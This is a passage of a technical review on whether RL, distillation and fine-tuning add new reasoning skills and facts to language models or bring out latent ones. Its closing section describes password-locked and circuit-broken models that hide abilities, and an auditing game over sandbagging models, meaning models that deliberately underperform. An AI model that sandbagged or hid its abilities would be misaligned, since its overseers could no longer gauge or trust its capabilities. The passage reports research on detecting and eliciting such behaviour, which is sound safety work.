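On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered on average about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models for four RL-trained pairs. The paper reports 11% for distilled pairs. The four distilled pairs average about 8%, or 11% with QwQ-32B, which its developers trained by SFT and then RL.

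Three of the pairs have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. These are their results on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill (SFT) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23% |
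| QwQ (SFT, then RL) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 23% |

Recovery also depends on problem difficulty. The RL-trained 32-billion-parameter pair recovered 94% of the gap on the easier GSM8K problems but only 49% on a second set of competition problems. The smallest RL-trained pair recovered 95% and 107% on the two competition sets, but its gap on each was under 10 points.

The pair that Ward and colleagues studied is one of the four distilled pairs, and its hybrid recovered between −6% and 1%. The two studies agree about this pair. Its base model has activations that a reasoning model can use, but steering the base model does not make it reason like one.

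### What the hybrid gets from the running reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform. But the hybrid runs the complete reasoning model at every token instead of using a separate rule for when to take those steps.

This gives the hybrid a lot of help. In the RL-trained pairs, it steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens. At the rest, the base and reasoning models agree, so the hybrid writes the same token the reasoning model would have written. If it also copied the reasoning model's token wherever the two disagreed, it would be identical to the reasoning model and recover 100% by construction. The experiment therefore measures how much is recovered when a choice among a few vectors replaces the exact token at each disagreement.

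By a rough estimate, the interventions could carry enough information to dictate the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few of them. In a 400-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, choosing among 15 vectors 48 times can convey up to 190 bits, and the positions of the steered tokens can convey up to another 210. The final answer to a mathematics problem may need only 10 or 20 bits. Disagreement between the two models can also show where the base model is wrong. If the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54 and the reasoning model would write 56, the hybrid intervenes at the mistake.

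The team's control experiments, on two RL-trained pairs, show that several parts of the hybrid matter:

| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered, 1.5 billion parameters | Gap recovered, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | about 77% | about 77% |
| Random choice among the trained vectors | 20–28% | 20–28% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% | 28% |
| Random directions instead of trained vectors | −28% | −13% |

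The trained vectors and the reasoning model's choices of when to use each step are both clearly necessary. No version tested replaced the running reasoning model with a small classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If such a classifier worked nearly as well, the rule for making those choices would be simple and separable from the rest of the reasoning model.

But help from the reasoning model can't by itself explain the difference between RL and distillation. Distilled pairs also had this help, and in the 32-billion-parameter comparison they had it on about twice as many tokens. The vectors also fitted the RL-trained models' predictions better during training. RL may stay closer to what the base model can do, as Venhoff and colleagues believe. A simpler possibility is that RL changes fewer predictions and in more regular ways, so a handful of vectors can reproduce the changes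 more easily. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might raise the figures for distilled models.

An experiment without a second model supports the idea that RL can teach a model when to use methods it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve disguised arithmetic problems in two ways, working forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result. Each method suits one of two problem types, but the SFT examples paired methods and problems at random. RL then raised accuracy on longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because the model learned, within about 40 training steps, which method to use for each type.

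Models that had seen only one method never found the other. With the forward method alone, RL raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 58.3%. With the backward method alone, RL raised accuracy from 24.5% to 50.8%. Almost all of that gain came from problems that suit the backward method, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. RL can therefore also make a known method more reliable.

### Steering vectors trained by RL

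Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used RL to train steering vectors directly. Each layer has one vector, which is added to its activations at every token of every problem. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 100,000 trained numbers for this, far more than TinyLoRA's 13, but they can only shift activations by a fixed amount. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

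| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most probable token each time | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One trained vector per layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

With random sampling as the baseline, the vectors recover about 97% of the gap for Qwen and 96% for Llama. But always picking the most probable token closes about a third of that gap for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama without any training, so part of RL's effect here is to make the model's choices less random.

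A vector in Qwen's last layer alone closed about half the gap, and its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without changing the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. Presumably these openings lead into a worked solution, which the model could already write.

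The vectors in earlier layers do more than this. With a single vector in one of Qwen's middle layers, the model scored about 40, close to its score with vectors in every layer. The team has not worked out how the single vector does this. The result fits a conclusion that *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches from different evidence. In that paper, RL improved behaviour by changing the distribution of outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same.

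The vectors also work in related models, though unevenly. Sinii and colleagues added vectors from one model to another of the same size and family, and compared the gain with the gain from the second model's own vectors. Vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of that gain, compared with 55% for the corresponding 7-billion-parameter models. Vectors from the mathematical version of the 7-billion-parameter model made the instruction-tuned version worse (−34%). Fine-tuning evidently leaves some of these directions in place and disturbs others.

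### Carrying a direction to a model of another size

Models of different sizes have activation vectors of different lengths, so a vector from one can't be used directly in another. In their "Master Key Hypothesis", Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that abilities correspond to directions in a low-dimensional subspace, and that a linear map can carry such a direction from one model to another.

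The method transfers a desired behaviour from a source model to a target model without training either one. It first runs the source with and without the behaviour and subtracts the activations to get a direction at each layer. It then runs both models on the same unlabelled questions, keeps the few directions along which each model's activations vary most, and fits the linear map that best turns the source's activations into the target's. Finally, it applies this map to the source's direction and adds the result to the target's activations.

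In the first test, the behaviour was step-by-step reasoning. The source's two conditions were a prompt that asked for reasoning and a prompt that asked only for the answer. The target always got the second kind of prompt. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Target | Source | Without the vector | With the vector | With a reasoning prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
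| Qwen1.5-14B | 7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| gemma-2-9B | 2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| gemma-2-2B | 9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |

Adding the vector has roughly the same effect as the prompt and fails in the same cases. The smallest Gemma model can barely solve these problems even when prompted to reason, and a direction from a model more than four times its size doesn't help much. But a direction from the small model took the larger one from 3.0% to 60.1%. Since the small model hardly had the skill, its direction must have switched on step-by-step reasoning that the larger model could already do well, rather than adding the skill itself.

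In the second test, all the models got a reasoning prompt, and the source's direction came from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. A direction from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised the 14-billion-parameter base model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.8%. That 67.8% is a weak benchmark, because the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on the same test, and on Minerva Math the larger post-trained model did worse than its own base.

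Gains were smaller with Ministral-3, another model family. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7% to at most 54.0% on AGIEval Math, closing about 17% of the gap to its post-trained version. Some transfers lowered scores, including one that took the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 52.3% to 49.5%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their method can bring out only abilities the target model already has. The Gemma results support this for step-by-step reasoning. In most cases, adding a direction reproduces only part of the improvement in mathematics that comes from post-training.

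### What base models can do with many samples

All these experiments look inside the model. A separate dispute concerns what models can produce, and it turns on a measure called pass@k. A model gets $k$ tries at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one try is correct. If each try succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large $k$ estimates the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

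Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The RL-trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

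RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. RL then raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, and average pass@256 drops to about 51%.

The team read the base models' solutions to check whether lucky guesses explained their success. On 24 out of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved at all, it produced at least one fully correct chain of reasoning. The curves looked the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base at every $k$, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that distillation adds more than RL does.

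Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL-trained models' solutions already lie within the base model's distribution. For each of two competition problems, they took 16 solutions generated after RL training and measured the base model's perplexity on them (the exponential of its average loss per token). The perplexity was as low as it was on the base model's own more typical solutions.

A perplexity check can miss the few tokens that matter most. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five tokens, each of which the base model would choose one time in a thousand. These tokens make the solution a million billion times less likely than if those five choices had been certain, but they raise its perplexity by only about 3.5%, because perplexity averages over all 1,000 tokens.

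### Why a rare correct answer is weak evidence

Softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, so any model would eventually solve every problem given enough tries. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number. However, this does not show how much the model contributed to the success.

Answers on AIME, one of the benchmarks in the dispute, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has no information about the answer, but it is right about once in a thousand tries, which gives it a pass@1024 of about 64%. A model that writes a correct 200-line program once in a thousand tries has the same success rate, but it must have contributed nearly all of the necessary information, because random typing would never produce that program.

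It is therefore useful to compare a model's success rate with that of a model without the ability. Going from one success in a thousand to near certainty takes about 10 bits of selection. That is a tiny part of the information needed to write the program from scratch, but it is all the information in an AIME answer. Reading the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, helps distinguish these cases, but they could read only a small sample.

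A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a person who can't recognize the correct solution. In RL, a program checks the attempts during training, and the trained model no longer needs it. If whether a model possesses an ability depends on a budget, as Li and Liu hold, that budget should include checking as well as sampling.

### Skills that RL combines

The replies to Yue and colleagues concern problems that the base model fails to solve even with many tries. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarizes an early reply, *ProRL* (2025), as claiming that RL can train a model to solve such problems if it goes on long enough. However, it is hard to know what text an ordinary model saw in pretraining.

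To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented a set of functions that transform strings of letters (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025). They first taught a model each function separately, then used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. This skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

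Yuan and colleagues add in their summary that RL on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. RL made models good at individual skills, but they mostly could not solve problems that needed two of those skills together. So the training problems themselves have to require combining skills.

Larger models show the same benefit from practice at combining. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, models with 4 to 30 billion parameters did better on chains of three problems, with the smallest model improving from 40.3% to 69.4% and the largest from 58.5% to 78.4%. These are average accuracies over eight tries, so they don't show whether the untrained models could have solved the chains occasionally.

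Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case in which RL failed to teach combination. They took a model that could solve single problems and trained it with RL on chains of three to five. Accuracy did not improve unless the earlier SFT had included some chains of two. They describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The starting success rate may explain part of the difference. A model learns nothing through RL from a problem it never solves, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) stresses. If a model solves a chain once in 10,000 tries and training samples eight answers per problem, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a success. Yuan and colleagues trained on shorter combinations, which would have given their model more successes to learn from.

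Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training, as well as expression structures absent from training. They mastered expressions that divide evenly into smaller parts before deeply nested ones.

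### Problems the base model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selects problems that the base model failed in all 256 tries and finds that RL makes a fair number of them solvable. It attributes the fall in overall pass@256 to overtraining. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's.

Some of the newly solved problems may be due to chance. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it will fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time. In a second set of 256 tries, it would still have about a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once. A fair test therefore needs a fresh set of samples from the base model on the same problems.

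The best evidence that RL can build something new comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who controlled all of their small transformer's pretraining data. The model first learned rules for rewriting strings of letters. In RL, it then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for the right final letter. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit only at the easiest of the five difficulty levels.

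At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After RL, it solved problems at these levels within 16 tries, although the training problems came only from the three easier levels. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step, and they found that the model had learned valid shortcuts that combine rules into one step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the string "bae" takes two steps to become "a", and the trained model did it in one. These shortcuts were rare early in training but became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 iterations.

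Training only on the model's own successful answers worked less well because the model learned to copy everything in them, including invalid steps. The RL method, GRPO, also uses the failures. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Training only on the successes reinforces the shortcut because half of them contain it, while GRPO suppresses the shortcut because it is more common among the failures.

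The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough. RL therefore built the procedures from parts that pretraining had supplied in a suitable form.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught it to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, using invented symbols for the gates so that it could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. On circuits too long for this method, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 tries. After RL, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

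The length limit is the main reason the untrained model can't solve these problems. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of them one step at a time. RL added a shorter procedure for a task whose basic steps the model could already perform. This is more than choosing among complete solutions the model already produced, but less than creating a new ability from nothing.

This seems to conflict with the formula in which RL only multiplies the base model's probabilities because that formula treats each prompt separately. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so practice on easy problems also changes its answers to hard ones. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million tries, and its pass@1024 is about 0.1%. If RL on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model solves the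 long problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly describes RL as improving steps the model can already manage until long solutions become possible, and counts the result as a new ability. But the base model in this example could already do each step fairly often, so a pass@1024 near zero does not show that a base model lacks the parts of the solution.

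## Facts a model partly knows and facts it lacks

Facts are easier to test than skills. A model may be able to build a skill from steps it already performs, but it can't work out by reasoning that the code for "ataxia" in a medical vocabulary is HP:0001251. A model that reliably gives the code must have stored the link, and researchers can look for traces of it before fine-tuning starts.

### Checking a fact before training

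The usual check is to ask the same question many times. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, after ten different sets of four worked examples. With each set they recorded one answer from deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, and 16 random samples. The 170 answers placed each fact in one of four categories:

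| Category | Deterministic answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Varying the worked examples matters because a model can fail to recall a fact with one prompt and recall it with another. When the team used fewer than ten sets of examples, the fine-tuned model later correctly answered more of the questions whose answers it supposedly hadn't known.

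Sampling can still miss a fact, just as it can miss a rare solution to a reasoning problem. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, 50 samples will all be wrong about 60% of the time.

### How much faster a model learns what it half knows

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, from January 2026, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 800 term-code pairs from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Before training, the model gave 22 correct codes with deterministic decoding. The study counted each remaining fact as latent if at least one of 50 random samples was correct. It then trained a low-rank adapter for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with five wordings of each question.

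| | Latent facts | Facts with no correct sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first correct answer | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of facts per epoch | 9.7% of facts per epoch |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The average of 11.4 epochs is probably too low, since the model still had not learned roughly 30% of those facts when training stopped. Within the latent group, facts that appeared in at least 10% of samples took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, and the rest took 3.4.

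The study's overall success rate of 71.9% implies that only about 60 facts were latent. Random guessing among the vocabulary's 18,961 codes would produce about two of these, so most of them probably reflect traces of knowledge. The model learned latent facts at about 2.7 times the rate of the others, even after the study adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical articles and annotations, so popularity doesn't fully explain the difference.

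The starting probabilities should give partly known facts some advantage. A code that the model already gives 2% of the time takes 5.6 bits to specify, while one of 18,961 equally likely codes takes 14.2 bits. The study suggests that latent knowledge narrows the model's search in this way, but it measured only learning curves. Without data on activations or weight changes, it cannot show whether training strengthened an existing link or added a new one alongside it.

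A second experiment used codes from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for the functions of genes. The model trained on 400 pairs and was tested on 400 others. Of the 379 held-out codes it initially got wrong, it got 22 right at some point during training. These were concentrated among the roughly 40 terms of which it had latent knowledge. Fine-tuning can thus bring out a partly known fact without an example of it, but it almost never helped with facts the model had not answered correctly in any sample.

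In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns unknown facts more slowly than known ones during fine-tuning. Performance on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned all the training facts. Facts the model only partly knew, labeled MaybeKnown, were the most useful for training. Training on them alone gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts and 37.5% for Unknown ones.

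### Facts a model stores but almost never states

Sampling can detect a fact only if the model sometimes generates it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) therefore gives the model a list of candidate answers and scores each one. It measures knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than the output probabilities do, the model has hidden knowledge.

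One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities strongly favoured "BMW" and ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

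The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs, across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 tries.

The 9% figure probably overestimates fully known facts. A random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five if there were four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, and about one time in a hundred if there were a hundred. A probe might also favour "Volvo Buses" because "Volvo" appears in the question. However, the right answers in the probe's training data were ones the model gave by deterministic decoding, so training did not push the probe towards improbable answers.

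If a model holds such facts, the right training should bring some of them out. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without written reasoning. They rewarded only correct answers and removed test questions about facts in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. With SFT on the same training questions instead, its accuracy was 29.5%.

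RL was more likely to correct a wrong answer if the right one had appeared more often in 128 samples before training. When the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, RL corrected about 52% of the wrong answers. When it had never appeared, RL still corrected 6% to 13%. Some of these corrections may come from learning what kind of answer a question calls for, or from better guessing, but RL could not have taught the models these facts directly. Without RL, the models did nearly as well when they had 256 tries per question, so most of the gain came from making rare right answers common.

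RL benefited most from hard training questions. Questions that the models never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. During training the models occasionally produced a right answer to one of these questions, and RL reinforced it. RL failed on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy.

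### Failures of storage and failures of recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the article's text up to that fact, could supply it in at least one of two tests. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four stand-alone questions about it, two in each direction. One direction might ask where the band Oasis first played, and the other which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

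GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. Smaller models more often lacked the facts altogether. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

The definitions exaggerate the recall problem, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four of four tests to know it. If it passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 99% of facts and know 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. In practice the test results are correlated, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

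Comparisons are more convincing when they use the same definitions throughout. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least popular fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Models also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text, unless they could choose from a list of answers.

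Written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons that writing out reasoning helps recall. Writing more tokens lets the model do more computation, whatever the tokens mean, and stating related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

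### When a stored fact is out of reach

Fine-tuning cannot always fix a recall failure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with models whose entire training data they controlled. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, always giving the birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. They pretrained a small model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

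The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, although it had memorized every answer. A larger model and more pretraining did not help. When pretraining instead included five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, the model answered 96.6% of the questions correctly after the same fine-tuning.

Probes showed why. After pretraining on one biography per person, a probe at the person's name could identify the employer only about as well as guessing. Probes could identify it only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta" instead of linking the name to Meta. A question gives only the name, so the model lacks the other facts it needs to infer the employer. Birth dates, which came straight after the name, were a partial exception,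 and the probe at the name identified them 33% of the time. After varied pretraining, probes at the name could identify all six facts.

Fine-tuning on answers about other people teaches the model how to respond to questions, but it doesn't create the missing link from each name to each fact. However, when some people had several biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about people with only one.

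This may be why models pretrained on ordinary text do better. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had such models memorize invented facts in a single form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where the meaningless token [X] stood for "mother". In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized 100 such pairs for the relation "author" and was then fine-tuned on one of them, with the question in one ordinary wording. It then answered correctly about all the facts in that wording, and its accuracy was about 76% in new wordings. The method worked in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

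The two results are compatible. In the second experiment, only [X] separated the name from the answer, so the model had little else to link the answer to, and its earlier training had already included many ways of expressing the same relation. So a fact that appears in only one form can sometimes be recovered. But a fact that fine-tuning fails to bring out may still be in the weights, and giving the model the original text is a better test of whether it is stored.

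### The cost of teaching new facts

A model can learn facts it lacks, but this can make it worse at recalling facts it already knows. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on Unknown facts in 2024, its accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, errors rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

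They suspected that the model was learning to give answers without any stored knowledge to support them. The damage extended to types of question absent from the training data, which fits this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause, interference between similar names. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names made from parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million invented names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with identifiers it never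 fell by more than 4. If the model were running out of capacity or learning to guess, both kinds should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

The rank-one form of a gradient step suggests how this happens. If training on an activation $h$ changes a weight matrix by $-\eta g h^\top$, the matrix's output for another activation $h'$ changes by

$$\Delta W h' = -\eta\, g\,(h \cdot h')$$

The side effect is proportional to the overlap between the two activations. Suppose the activations for Bergadena and Milan have length one and an overlap of 0.7. Training that raises the score of "Greece" by 3 for Bergadena also raises it by 2.1 for Milan. If "Italy" had led "Greece" by 2 for Milan, the model now answers "Greece".

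When the team varied the overlap in four steps with 10,000 new facts, the loss rose with the overlap, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. The theory matches the results only qualitatively. It predicts that interference grows with the number of facts times their mean squared overlap. The average cosine similarity with real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for invented names, so a million identifiers should have done more damage than 10,000 names. They did less, perhaps because even unrelated activations share a component that inflates the cosines.

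Kaplan and colleagues could also separate learning the task from learning the facts. They trained the same model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and restricted which weights could change:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feedforward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model to answer in the right format but almost none of the new facts. To add facts with less damage, the team trained all the weights and penalized changes in the model's output probabilities relative to a copy saved after one epoch on known facts. This reduced the drop on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. Penalizing changes in the weights worked much less well.

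Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts on a large scale, but each new fact generally needs its own examples and more repetition than a latent one. In the medical study, which used five wordings of each fact per epoch, the model was trained on a latent fact about 15 times before it first answered correctly, compared with at least 57 times for a fact it apparently lacked. Yang and colleagues' models, by contrast, became better at recalling facts that had no examples in the RL data.

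## Tests on models with known hidden behaviours

For an ordinary model, there is no record of whether an ability was present before fine-tuning. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a hidden ability or behaviour. Because they know what they trained into the model, they can check whether a method finds it, and whether the method also wrongly reports it in models that lack it.

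### Recovering a locked ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes experiments on models of about 7 billion parameters whose abilities on several tasks were locked behind a password. The tasks included programming, competition mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations.

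They suggest that a long answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorize. A locked model has two ways of answering, and each demonstration is evidence about which one the trainer wants. If the strong way gets 60% of exam questions right and the weak way 30%, one correct letter favours the strong way by only two to one. If each token of a correct 200-token program is 10% more likely under the strong way, the whole program favours it by about 190 million to one.

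The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama-7B outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden ability, no matter how many answers they trained on. RL worked only if the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model had been trained to imitate a very weak model.

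A lock that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. In a toy task, unlocking small transformers took two to four times as much data when they had learned the lock from the start of training rather than through fine-tuning.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, and added a tougher model organism made by circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activations as well as its answers to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of organism, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the tougher organism's ability.

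Unlike steering, fine-tuning can change the weights that implement the lock, and the demonstrations provide a target for that change. A steering vector shifts the activations in the same way on every input, and a researcher without the password can't find a good vector by comparing locked and unlocked activations. Finding the vector may be a bigger obstacle than the fixed shift, since vectors trained by RL achieved most of the gain from full fine-tuning on mathematics.

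However, fine-tuning doesn't always work best. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested organisms of both kinds built from Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table shows accuracy after each method.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
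|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training a few selected components | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning recovered less than prompting did, and less than an intervention with far fewer trainable parameters. In the team's main experiments, fine-tuning used only four demonstrations. If it also used four here, and the questions had four options, the answers contained at most 8 bits of information. The poor result would then fit the earlier finding that MMLU needs hundreds of bits.

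### When training improves harmless models

A method that raises the score of a model with a hidden ability may raise other models' scores as well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and the blue team had to identify them. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.)

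Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the right task fully brought out the hidden abilities of both models, although the team didn't test one of them this way until after the game. But the same training raised a harmless model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points. The blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, even after it was allowed to use fine-tuning.

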